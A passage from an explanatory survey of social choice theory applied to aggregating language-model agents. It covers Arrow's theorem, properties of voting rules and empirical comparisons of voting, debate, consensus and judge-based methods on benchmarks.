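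The theorem doesn't apply to a random ballot because the profile alone doesn't determine the result. The probability that a random ballot ranks A above B is the share of agents that do, so it meets a version of IIA for probabilities. It also respects unanimity, never produces a cycle and has no permanent dictator. Its drawback is that it sometimes selects an unpopular ballot.

Another solution is to limit the profiles that can occur. Suppose five agents estimate how many weeks a project will take, and each prefers numbers closer to its own estimate. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when preferences have a single peak along a line like this. With an odd number of agents, the middle agent's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so if the estimates are 3, 4, 6, 9 and 30 weeks, the group chooses 6. Competing proofs or legal arguments can rarely be ordered along such a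 line.

Weakening the ordering condition is of limited help. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, and the other conditions hold, the rule must be an oligarchy. When all the oligarchy's members prefer one option to another, that becomes the collective preference, and each member can veto a collective preference it opposes.

### Do scores escape the theorem?

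Arrow allowed only rankings as input because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). If the agents' scores share a unit, adding them meets natural counterparts of all five conditions. The totals always form a ranking, they respect unanimity, no agent is a dictator, and the order of A and B depends only on the scores for A and B.

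Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem unless we can compare them between agents. If we can't, then multiplying one agent's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must leave the collective ranking unchanged. In the five-agent example, agent 5 gives A 0 points and C 10. Dividing its scores by ten makes these 0 and 1, so a gap of ten points must have the same effect as a gap of one. Such changes can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. A rule that compares A and C using only their scores can therefore depend only on which of them each agent scored higher. Rankings already contain this information, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

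If we can compare the levels of the agents' scores but not the gaps between them, we can still tell which agent is worst off, so we can choose the alternative whose lowest score is highest. In the five-agent example, that is C, whose lowest score is 4, compared with 1 for B and 0 for A. Rescaling each agent's scores to a common range gives the scores a common unit but gives up IIA, as we saw when adding the absurd answer D let C overtake B.

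### Testing a table of criteria

Zhao and colleagues compare six rules on IIA and four other criteria. The majority criterion requires an alternative to win if more than half the agents rank it first. A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots can't make it lose. A rule is consistent if two groups that would separately choose the same alternative also choose it when they vote together. The Condorcet criterion requires the Condorcet winner to win whenever there is one.

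| Rule | Majority | Monotonic | Consistent | IIA | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Range voting | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Plurality | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Borda | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Instant runoff | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Small examples show most of the failures. In the five-agent example, range voting chooses C, although A has three of the five first places and beats both rivals head to head. In the changed ballots above, three agents report A B C and two report B C A. A still has a majority of first places and is the Condorcet winner, but Borda chooses B. In the nine-agent profile, the Condorcet winner B loses to A under plurality and to C under instant runoff.

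Instant runoff's failure of monotonicity is harder to believe without an example. Suppose 17 agents vote as follows:

| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A B C |
| 5 | C A B |
| 4 | B C A |
| 2 | B A C |

C has the fewest first places, so the rule eliminates it. Its five ballots transfer to A, which wins by 11 to 6. Now suppose the last two agents move A up to first place and report A B C. B then has the fewest first places, so the rule eliminates B instead. Its four remaining ballots transfer to C, and A loses to C by 9 to 8 because two agents ranked A higher.

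Ranked pairs fails consistency for the same reason that Condorcet-consistent rules generally do. In an earlier example, adding six evenly balanced ballots to five others changed the Condorcet winner from A to B. The six ballots alone gave a three-way tie, so a consistent rule would have kept A, the only alternative that won or tied in both groups.

The "yes" for range voting under IIA holds only for a weaker requirement than Arrow's, one that lets the collective order of two alternatives depend on the agents' scores for them. Range voting fails IIA as Arrow defined it. If agent 5 lowered its score for C from 10 to 6, it would still rank C first, but A would win with 23 points against 22 each for B and C. The collective order of A and C would change although no agent had changed how it ranks the two.

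Even then, the agents must not adjust their scores when the options change. An agent that always gives its favourite option 10 and its least favourite 0 is rescaling its own ballot, which affects IIA just as rescaling by the developer would. Language models may also score an answer differently depending on what else is in the prompt. A developer can prevent this by asking for each score in a separate prompt, but then the agents cannot compare answers side by side.

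The entries for the random ballot hold for the probabilities of different rankings, but may not hold if we look only at winners. In the nine-agent profile, A wins with probability 4/9 and C with probability 3/9. Withdrawing B raises C's chance to 5/9, above A's. Consistency doesn't hold for single draws either, because two groups might each draw a ballot for A and then draw one for B when they vote together.

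### The same problem in machine-learning ensembles

Developers combined models long before language models existed. A random forest, for example, averages the scores of many decision trees. Kedziora (2024), in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, carries Arrow's argument over to such systems. Suppose there are at least three possible labels, and each model can produce scores in any order. Then an ensemble that doesn't simply follow one model must, for some scores, do at least one of the following:

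- ignore a preference that all the models share;
- change its choice between two labels although no model has reversed its order of them;
- change its choice when someone adds or removes a label that it would not have chosen.

Averaging leads to the second kind of instability. In Kedziora's example, three trees each give class 1 a score of 0.40. For one input, their scores for class 2 are 0.34, 0.35 and 0.50, which average 0.3967, so the ensemble predicts class 1. For a similar input, only the first tree's score for class 2 changes, from 0.34 to 0.36. The average rises to 0.4033 and the ensemble predicts class 2, though every tree ranks the classes as before. Plurality voting has the same weakness, because a model that moves a third label to the top takes its vote away from the label it previously ranked first. Learning the weights from data doesn't help if more than one model has a positive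 weight and none has a negative one.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores mean. The first tree did become more confident in class 2, and a rule that uses confidence has to switch at some point. But its users may find it hard to explain why an update changed the system's answer when no model changed its ranking. The instability comes from the same diversity that makes models worth combining, and it disappears when all the models agree on the order of the labels. Kedziora shows that they will agree if each of them learns the true order from unlimited data.

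### Measuring violations by degree

A rule fails IIA if it breaks the condition on even one profile, however unlikely. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, instead measure how badly a rule violates a condition on a given profile. For IIA, they remove each alternative in turn, apply the rule again and count how many of the remaining pairs change order. A score of 1 means no pair ever changes order, and 0 means the order always reverses completely.

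The second score extends unanimity to majorities. It is based on the pair of alternatives on which the fewest agents agree with the collective ranking. If at least half agree, the score is 1. Otherwise, it is *M*/(1 − *M*), where *M* is the share that agrees. Arrow's theorem then becomes the statement that only a dictatorship scores 1 for IIA and more than 0 for unanimity on every profile.

We can apply both measures to the nine-agent profile.

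| Rule | Collective ranking | IIA score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A C B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Instant runoff | C A B | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Ranked pairs | B C A | 1 | 1 |

On this profile, plurality gets the lowest possible score on IIA, because removing any one alternative reverses the order of the other two. Ranked pairs gets the highest possible score, but would not on a profile with a majority cycle.

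Sana and colleagues applied their measures to 1,070 Scottish local elections and to simulated ones. Of the five rules they compared, Borda most often had the highest scores on both measures. In one ward in Renfrewshire, Borda scored 0.93 for IIA and 1.00 for majorities, while plurality scored 0.80 and 0.44. They didn't test ranked pairs or any other Condorcet-consistent rule, so the results don't show that Borda is the best ranked rule. The researchers avoid calling these conditions "fairness". They think stability and respect for majorities may suit cooperating agents, but in politics these qualities can leave a large minority without representation.

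### To whom is fairness owed?

Social choice theory usually assumes that the voters are also the people who live with the result, but when AI agents vote, these are often different parties. Zhao and colleagues note that people may value taking part in a decision even when they lose, while language-model agents, in their view, gain nothing from it. If so, a developer does not wrong an agent by silencing it, and the reason to count its ballot is to improve the decision or protect somebody else.

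Equal votes for agents can mean unequal treatment of any people they represent, for example if one agent speaks for a thousand customers and another for a single supplier. Equal votes for people may not be enough either. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, in a choice between two options, weighting each person's vote by how much that person stands to gain or lose maximises total utility.

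Many people affected by a decision have no agent. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder. They treat the deployed system as a social choice function, which lets us ask whether it responds to stakeholders' preferences as a fair voting rule would. They add that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and that the public should help set those weights.

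Fairness to the alternatives matters when people have a stake in them too, such as job applicants or people who submitted competing proposals. If the alternatives are possible answers to a factual question, nobody is treated unfairly when a wrong answer loses. The developer still has a reason to treat the answers alike, because a rule that favours whichever answer comes first will make avoidable mistakes.

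### Equal treatment of agents and alternatives

A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when agents exchange ballots. Plain sums, plurality, Borda and ranked pairs all meet this condition, but a fixed decider doesn't. Weighting votes by accuracy also breaks it, although agents with the same record still count equally. A random ballot treats agents equally before the draw, since each has the same chance of being chosen, but the chosen agent then decides alone. Drawing a new agent for each question spreads this power over time, while drawing only once at the start makes one agent the dictator for every question.

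A rule is neutral if relabelling the alternatives merely relabels the result. All three families can meet this condition, including a fixed decider that returns its own favourite. Breaking ties alphabetically violates neutrality. So does requiring a two-thirds majority to approve a risky action, but a developer may have good reason to favour caution, as a court does when it presumes innocence. A neutral rule doesn't correct the agents' own biases. If models tend to prefer whichever answer has the label A, a neutral count will pass that preference on to the result.

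No rule that always picks a single winner without using chance can be both anonymous and neutral. Suppose one agent votes for A and another for B, and the rule picks A. If the agents swap ballots, anonymity requires that A still wins. But swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the labels A and B, so neutrality requires that B wins. A rule that meets both conditions must therefore allow ties or break them by lot.

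### Proportionality

Proportionality requires that a large group with shared preferences have influence in proportion to its size. A single decision can't be divided, so this condition matters mainly when a system makes many decisions or chooses several alternatives at once. If the same 60% of agents always vote together, they win every decision under plurality. They also win every decision when scores are added, if both sides' preferences are equally strong. A random ballot with a new draw for each decision gives the other 40% of agents about 40% of the decisions.

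*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for public rankings of language models. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order *a b c d e f*, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The website LMArena asks users to compare two responses at a time, and uses these comparisons to estimate one quality score for each model. Here the top three would be *a*, *b* and *c*, so anyone who tried only those would miss *f*, the favourite of 40% of users.

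A second group of users can have exactly the same head-to-head results even though everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Rules that use only head-to-head results, including Borda, minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny, cannot distinguish the two groups. A proportional rule must use information about which preferences occur together on the same ballot.

Haghtalab and colleagues test proportionality by requiring that, for each model outside the top *k*, at most a share 1/*k* of users prefer it to every model in the top *k*. In the example, 40% of users prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*, which is more than the permitted third. Their method for choosing *k* models guarantees a limit of only about 16/*k*, which is more than 100% for a top ten and so rules nothing out. In experiments based on LMArena data, however, their methods did much better than this guarantee, while the standard ranking could violate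 the test.

Cities face a similar problem when residents vote on how to spend a public budget. Suppose ten voters have €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €30,000 each. Six voters support the same three projects, and the other four support a different one. The usual method, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, so the majority gets all three of its projects and the minority gets nothing. The method of equal shares gives each voter €10,000 to spend only on projects they support. The majority can then afford two projects and the minority one.

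### Language-model voters and proportional rules

Proportional methods may also handle inaccurate ballots better. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested this by asking language models to vote as particular people would. Each "voting persona" received information about a real voter, such as age, political views and preferred kinds of projects. The journal version (2026) reports more than 50,000 personas in 363 elections. The data came from US national elections and a 2023 campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose how to spend a public budget.

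The personas imitated people fairly well in simple choices but badly in complex ones. The share of head-to-head comparisons on which the persona's ballot matched the person's was 84.5% for the US elections, 28.0% for a survey with hypothetical projects in Aarau, and 5.7% for the real vote there. People's choices were also more consistent across ballot formats, at 97.1%, compared with a reported 71% to 76% for four of the models.

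The personas' collective results matched people's much more closely than their individual ballots did. Under equal shares and another proportional method, Phragmén's rule, the projects chosen by personas and by people agreed 69.9% on average, which was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which alone can raise agreement. Counting only as many of its winners as utilitarian greedy had reduced the advantage to 22.8%.

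Another experiment used personas as stand-ins for people likely to abstain. It removed 126 voters with low political engagement, then let personas vote in place of 94 of them. Under equal shares, these personas recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full vote than stand-ins for randomly chosen voters. Across three types of likely abstainer, the proportional methods recovered on average 7.5% more than utilitarian greedy.

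Majumdar and colleagues attribute the advantage to the projects' costs. Under equal shares, a cheap project needs few supporters, so it tends to win even when many ballots change. With 80% of voters missing, 84% of the winners stayed the same. A result that barely depends on who votes will also change little when personas vote inaccurately, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the personas represented anyone well. The comparison of budgeting methods comes from a single town, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers do not recommend replacing human voters with AI.

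## Which family gives more correct answers?

In most experiments on questions with known answers, a plain vote is about as accurate as any more elaborate way of counting the same ballots. Larger gains come from running more agents, or from giving the rule new information, such as a judge's assessment of each agent's reasoning.

### Ten rules on the same exam questions

Zhao and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2024. Ten copies of one language model independently ranked the options for each question, and the researchers applied different rules to the same rankings. They repeated this with eight models and three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro (ten options per question), and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

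The ten rules were the random ballot, range voting, six ranked rules (plurality, Bucklin, Borda, instant runoff, minimax and ranked pairs) and two versions of the informed dictator. In one version, an eleventh copy of the model read the ten ballots before deciding, while in the other it read random ballots presented as real. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs, for some of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

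| Model and benchmark | Random ballot | Informed dictator | Range voting | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 46.9 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 60.8 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU | 73.3 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU-Pro | 43.2 | 44.6 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 66.2 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 | 70.0 |

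Plurality beat the random ballot in 22 of the 24 combinations, but in half of the 24 it gained 0.6 points or less. The largest gain was 6.9 points, for GPT-4 on MMLU.

Plurality also beat the informed dictator in 18 combinations, even though the dictator needed an extra agent. The dictators seem to have relied heavily on the ballots instead of working out the answer themselves. When GPT-3.5 read random ballots on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 29.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen-2-72B's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 36.7%, but GPT-4's fell only from 92.8% to 87.3%.

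Range voting beat plurality in only five combinations. Three of these involved Llama-3-70B, for which range voting was the most accurate of the ten rules on every benchmark. Small models did badly with scores. On ARC-Challenge, switching from a random ballot to range voting lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 66.2% to 44.4% and Mistral-7B's from 71.0% to 53.1%. The small models may be worse at assigning scores than at ranking options, in which case no way of adding up their scores would help much.

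The range-voting results also mix the effect of the rule with that of the prompt, which asked agents for scores as well as rankings. A single GPT-4 agent was much more accurate on MMLU when it gave scores, and adding more agents hardly changed the result. So most of range voting's 5.1-point lead over the random ballot there came from asking for scores rather than from combining the agents' answers.

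### Why do the ranked rules differ so little?

The best and worst of the six ranked rules differed by less than one percentage point in 18 of the 24 combinations, and the largest gap was 2.3 points. No ranked rule was consistently the best. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Borda led for Llama-3-8B, instant runoff for GLM-4-9B and minimax for GPT-4.

We should expect the rules to differ little in accuracy when copies of one model vote. All the ranked rules here except Borda meet the majority criterion, so these five rules choose the same answer whenever more than half the agents rank it first. Suppose six or more of the ten agents rank the same answer first on 90% of questions. The five rules can then disagree only on the remaining 10%. If two of them pick different answers on a fifth of those, their overall accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points, and by less if each is sometimes right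 when the other is wrong.

The results fit this explanation. All six combinations with gaps of a point or more involved GPT-3.5 or one of the three smallest models, and four were on MMLU-Pro, where having ten options makes the vote more likely to split.

The rules differ more in how they order the losing answers. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the correct answer appeared among a rule's top two or three. Borda, ranked pairs and the informed dictator were the best at ranking wrong answers low, and plurality was worse because it counts only first choices. This matters if a developer wants to give a person a shortlist to check or to rule out the worst options.

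The rules' effects also vary by subject, which averages don't show. Compared with a random ballot, plurality's effect on GPT-3.5 ranged from a loss of 5.8% in one MMLU subject to a gain of 15.0% in another. With GPT-4, ranked pairs was 3.7% less accurate than plurality on professional accounting. With so many subjects and rules, some differences of this size would appear by chance, so they are weak grounds for choosing a different rule for each subject.

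### How many agents does a vote need?

Zhao and colleagues varied the group size for four models and found that most voting rules began to clearly beat the random ballot once there were at least three agents, enough for a majority to outvote someone. Borda needed a few more agents to reach its full accuracy.

The GPT models did noticeably worse with two agents than with one. Voting itself shouldn't cause this, because when the rule breaks ties at random, a pair of agents is right exactly as often as a single agent on average. The drop probably comes from how the software broke ties, and a developer can avoid it by using an odd number of agents or breaking ties at random.

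### More computation or a better rule?

A random ballot is as accurate on average as one agent, so the gap between it and plurality shows how much a developer gains by running ten agents and counting their votes. For GPT-4 on MMLU, that gain is 6.9 points. The choice of rule makes a smaller difference there, with plurality scoring 0.6 points higher than Borda on the same ballots. Counting ballots takes almost no computing power under any rule, so nearly all of it goes to running the agents.

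Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured both cost and accuracy on 2,450 difficult medical questions. They compared a single answer with a majority vote among five answers and with two designs that let the agents communicate. In one design, the open committee, agents reviewed each other's signed answers. The other, the evidence board, pooled the agents' arguments without names.

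| Method | Correct answers | Text processed, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote among five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |

Using five times the computation added 1.2 points, and doubling that for the committee added another 1.1. The evidence board's lead over voting was small enough to be chance. A vote among eleven agents would have used about as much computation as the committee, but the comparison didn't include one, so we can't tell whether reviewing answers was a better use of the computation than collecting more of them.

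The systems often failed to choose a correct answer that was among the initial answers. The share of questions with at least one correct initial answer was 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the share the systems answered correctly. When the most common initial answer was wrong but a minority had the right one, the committee still reported the most common answer 73% of the time.

### Does discussion improve a vote?

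Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether agents should discuss a question before voting on it. Groups of five agents, all copies of one small model, answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. In one condition, the researchers took a majority vote on the first answers. In the others, the agents read some or all of the other agents' answers and revised their own, or a central agent combined the answers in each round. The table gives average accuracy across the seven benchmarks, with two rounds of discussion.

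| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion, agents read all answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion, agents read some answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Discussion through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Further rounds mostly made the results worse. The central agent, which acts much like the chair in LLM Council, did worse than a single agent working alone.

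However, much of the difference comes from two of the seven benchmarks. On the arithmetic test, the Qwen team scored 99% with a vote and 43% with a central agent, and the gap on school maths problems was also large. Without those two benchmarks, the Qwen team averages 70.3% with full discussion, 69.1% with a vote and 68.5% with a central agent. With Llama, the vote stays ahead of both kinds of discussion even when the two maths benchmarks are left out.

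Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how agents respond to one another. Suppose an agent has *S* units of belief, of which *a* support the correct answer, so that it gives that answer with probability *p* = *a*/*S*. It then reads *n* other answers and adds one unit of belief for each. If the other agents are also right with probability *p* on average, the agent adds *np* units to the correct answer on average. Its expected probability of being right after the discussion is

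(*a* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*(*S* + *n*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

An agent with three units for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers, of which three are right on average, it will have an average of six units out of ten for the right answer, which is still 60%. Its accuracy is therefore a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one. Some discussions move the group towards the truth and others move it away, but agents don't improve on average. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

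Discussion before a vote can make the vote less accurate. If five agents independently choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. But if discussion first brings all five to the same answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

The argument assumes that a correct answer with a sound proof persuades an agent no more than a wrong answer does. If agents can recognise good arguments, the average can rise. To estimate the possible gain, Choi and colleagues had agents keep any correct answer they gave. The Qwen team's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds, but a working system could not do this because it requires the answer key. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, reached 76.3% after two rounds. That was better than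 ordinary discussion but no better than voting at the start.

Two further tests gave mixed results. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best discussion method did about equally well on school maths problems, scoring 94.3% and 94.0%. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. Discussion can therefore help, but a developer should compare it with a vote on the first answers before using it.

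### Votes, consensus and a judge

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways for a group to decide, keeping the discussion format fixed. Three agents, all running on Llama 3 8B but playing different experts, discussed questions from six benchmarks. In four of the methods, they voted by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, approving any number of them, or distributing up to 25 points among them. In the other three, they talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed.

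The study found that voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks and consensus 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. The reasoning result looks fragile. Its average depends heavily on a set of murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. Kaesberg had warned in an earlier master's thesis on the same results, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), that the small model had trouble following the instructions under consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B had no such trouble, and with it consensus scored slightly higher than voting on the mysteries, at 60.9% to 59.6%.

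Voting kept its advantage on one reasoning task, in which the agents had to find an answer in a passage or report that the passage didn't contain one. It scored about 13 points higher than consensus with both models. Voting did better when the passage contained an answer, but consensus was better at recognising questions without one, perhaps because several agents in a row had to accept a false answer before the group adopted it.

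The thesis also includes difficult mathematics problems and a judge (a "chair" in the terms used earlier) that reads the agents' final answers and writes a new one. The experiment covers all three families of rule, so averaging each method's scores across the seven tasks is useful.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 37.5 | 60.3 |
| Single vote (plurality) | 42.2 | 57.1 |
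| Ranked voting | 40.4 | 56.3 |
| Points to distribute (score-based) | 42.1 | 55.9 |
| Judge | 42.0 | 57.9 |
| Consensus, average of three versions | 37.3 | 56.4 |

Ranked voting, adding points and using a judge all scored within about two points of one another with either model. Scores on individual tasks often varied by that much or more between repeated runs, so we can't tell from this experiment which family is more accurate.

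It does show that a team may do worse than one agent. With the larger model, a single agent scored higher on average than every team, even though the teams used far more computation. The gap was widest in mathematics, where the single agent solved 26.7% of the problems, the team with a judge 19.2% and the team using plurality voting 12.0%. These teams discussed each problem for three rounds before voting, so the loss may come from the discussion rather than the vote.

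Approval voting is missing from the table because it often failed to produce a decision. On MMLU, the small model's agents approved of so many answers that 59% of discussions were still tied after five rounds. Approval voting may be useless for agents that rarely reject an answer, even though it works for people who disagree.

In a further test on multi-step reasoning questions, Kaesberg and colleagues found that adding agents tended to raise accuracy and adding rounds of discussion tended to lower it. The biggest improvement came from having all the agents write their own answers first and see the others' only between rounds, which raised average accuracy from 58.3% to 65.7%. This gain is larger than most of the differences between voting rules, and a developer can get it without changing how the votes are counted.

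### Does the best method depend on the model?

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared consensus with ranked voting on questions about Japanese civil law. The agents read one or more articles of the code and decided whether a statement followed from them. The table shows the average accuracy of three-agent teams over three years of questions. The column without discussion shows the accuracy of a majority vote on three separate answers.

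| Model | Vote without discussion | Consensus | Ranked voting after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus beat ranked voting with the two larger models but lost to it with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that capable models use the discussion to correct one another, while weaker ones agree too readily and do better if they can keep their own view until the vote. In one of their examples, an agent on the team noticed an exception in the law that an agent working alone had missed every time. In another, an agent misread a clause and the rest of the team accepted the mistake.

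Four models and 264 questions are not much evidence for a general rule about model size. Size is also an imprecise measure here, since Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The vote without discussion was probably weaker than it could have been, because the researchers set the models to give nearly the same output each time, and voting helps less when the answers barely vary. Even so, voting without discussion was the best method for both the strongest and the weakest model in the table.

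Voting also reveals disagreement between the models, which consensus hides. With mid-range models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A developer could therefore send the split cases to a lawyer.

### Giving the rule more information

All the rules so far count what the agents reported. A rule can also use how confident a model was in each answer. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. Each of four models answered every question up to 16 times. The paper measures confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words it produced, so the model didn't have to state how sure it was.

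One method simply took the most confident answer, which makes that run a dictator for the question. Another was a majority vote. A third, which they call Borda voting, ranks the *N* runs by confidence and gives the run in position *r* a weight of

(*N* − *r* + 1)<sup>α</sup>.

Each run adds its weight to the answer it chose. This differs from an ordinary Borda count, in which agents rank the alternatives. Suppose the most confident of three runs chooses X and the other two choose Y. If α is 0, every run has a weight of 1 and Y wins 2 to 1. If α is 1, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the two answers tie. If α is 2, X wins 9 to 5. As α grows, the rule moves from a majority vote towards letting the most confident run decide alone.

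The weighted vote did better than both the majority vote and the most confident answer. When the number of runs rose from 3 to 16, its accuracy went up by 3.5 points on average, while theirs went up by 2.8 and 1.1 points respectively. Most of the improvement came by the eighth run. The methods gave nearly the same results when at least three-quarters of the runs agreed. When no answer had half the votes, majority voting was right only about 32% of the time, and the confidence-weighted methods were 2.1 to 2.8 points more accurate.

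The comparison may make the weighted vote look slightly better than it is. The researchers searched for the best value of α and don't describe using a separate set of questions to do so. Since α = 0 is a majority vote, the best value can't do worse than a majority vote on the questions used to find it. Confidence still seems to carry some information, though less than the formula for optimal weights could use if the agents were well calibrated.

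A judge can add more information than confidence does because it reads the reasoning. Ji and colleagues tested this by applying different rules to the same 81,390 stored sets of answers. A majority vote was right 63.82% of the time. Combining each answer's vote count with a judge's ranking of the agents' reasoning raised accuracy to between 70.82% and 70.95%. Most of the gain came from cases where a popular wrong answer had outvoted the correct one.

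This is a much larger improvement than anyone has found by replacing plurality with Borda or ranked pairs. However, the change of rule also adds computation, because the judge has to read and compare the answers. The stored sets let us rule out better initial answers as the cause of the improvement, but not this extra computation.

The judge helped least on the hardest questions. Ji and colleagues measured how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where random ranking would succeed half the time. When very few of the original answers were correct, the judge did worse than chance, presumably because the wrong answers came with more convincing reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger share of the answers had to be correct before its rankings became reliable. A judge therefore works best when correct answers are in the minority but not extremely rare.

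### Mixed teams and newer models

Zhao and colleagues never mixed models within a group, and their strongest model was GPT-4. Later studies of mixed groups suggest that adding different models to a vote helps less than one might hope.

In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. The ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, and every version in which judges debated did worse than its strongest member alone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) added up to nine models to a majority vote on MMLU, starting with the most accurate. The best model alone was wrong 15.1% of the time, and the group's error rate stayed between 14.9% and 15.3%. Choosing models that complemented one another, and combining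 their answers with a statistical model of their errors, lowered the error rate to 14.1% with six models.

The usual explanation is that good models make many of the same mistakes, which more sophisticated ways of counting votes do little to correct. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), weighting judges by accuracy improved on a majority vote by only 0.2 points on one dataset.

Choosing models for their differences may therefore be better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 diverse teams with teams of similarly capable models, using majority voting in both. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the diverse teams gave 79.2 correct answers per 100 questions and the other teams gave 76.6. The diverse teams gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers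 on nine. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions unanswered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

We have less evidence about groups of the most capable models. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested how well panels of models judged the behavior of AI agents in risky situations. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 74.7% of 243 cases, and a five-judge panel was right in 76.5%. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much older GPT-4o raised the three-judge panel's accuracy to 78.4%, but that is a difference of about nine cases, which is too small to be much of a reason to prefer the older model. Panels with a judge from each of three companies did better than those with two judges from one company.

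*Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested quadratic voting, a score-based rule, in a mixed group of models. Each agent has a limited budget of units, and the number it uses on an answer is the square of the votes it gives that answer, so one vote uses one unit and three votes use nine. This lets agents express strong preferences but makes it hard to dominate the result. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the group reached 82.5% with the quadratic budget and 78.3% without it. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem. The researchers also ran the same procedure with copies of the best single model, a control that more studies ought to include. They attribute the mixed group's advantage to its diversity and not just to the extra computation.

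### What can multiple-choice tests not show?

Multiple-choice tests favour simple voting because they provide the alternatives and mark only the first choice. On an open question, the answers may all be different, in which case plurality produces only a tie. When only the first choice is marked, a rule gets no credit for ordering the remaining options well. An answer key also doesn't help when the agents' preferences conflict.

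*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole rankings. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions, and each model then ranked all six answers without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers used several rules to combine these rankings and compared the results with people's rankings on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated order.

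On the main set of questions, Kemeny had the highest average correlation with human judgments, at 0.367, followed by Copeland at 0.342, the best single model at 0.313 and Borda at 0.302. With a different measure of correlation, the Dodgson rule scored slightly higher than Kemeny, 0.370 to 0.362. Dodgson picks the alternative that would need the fewest swaps on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. These differences are small given how much the correlations varied from question to question.

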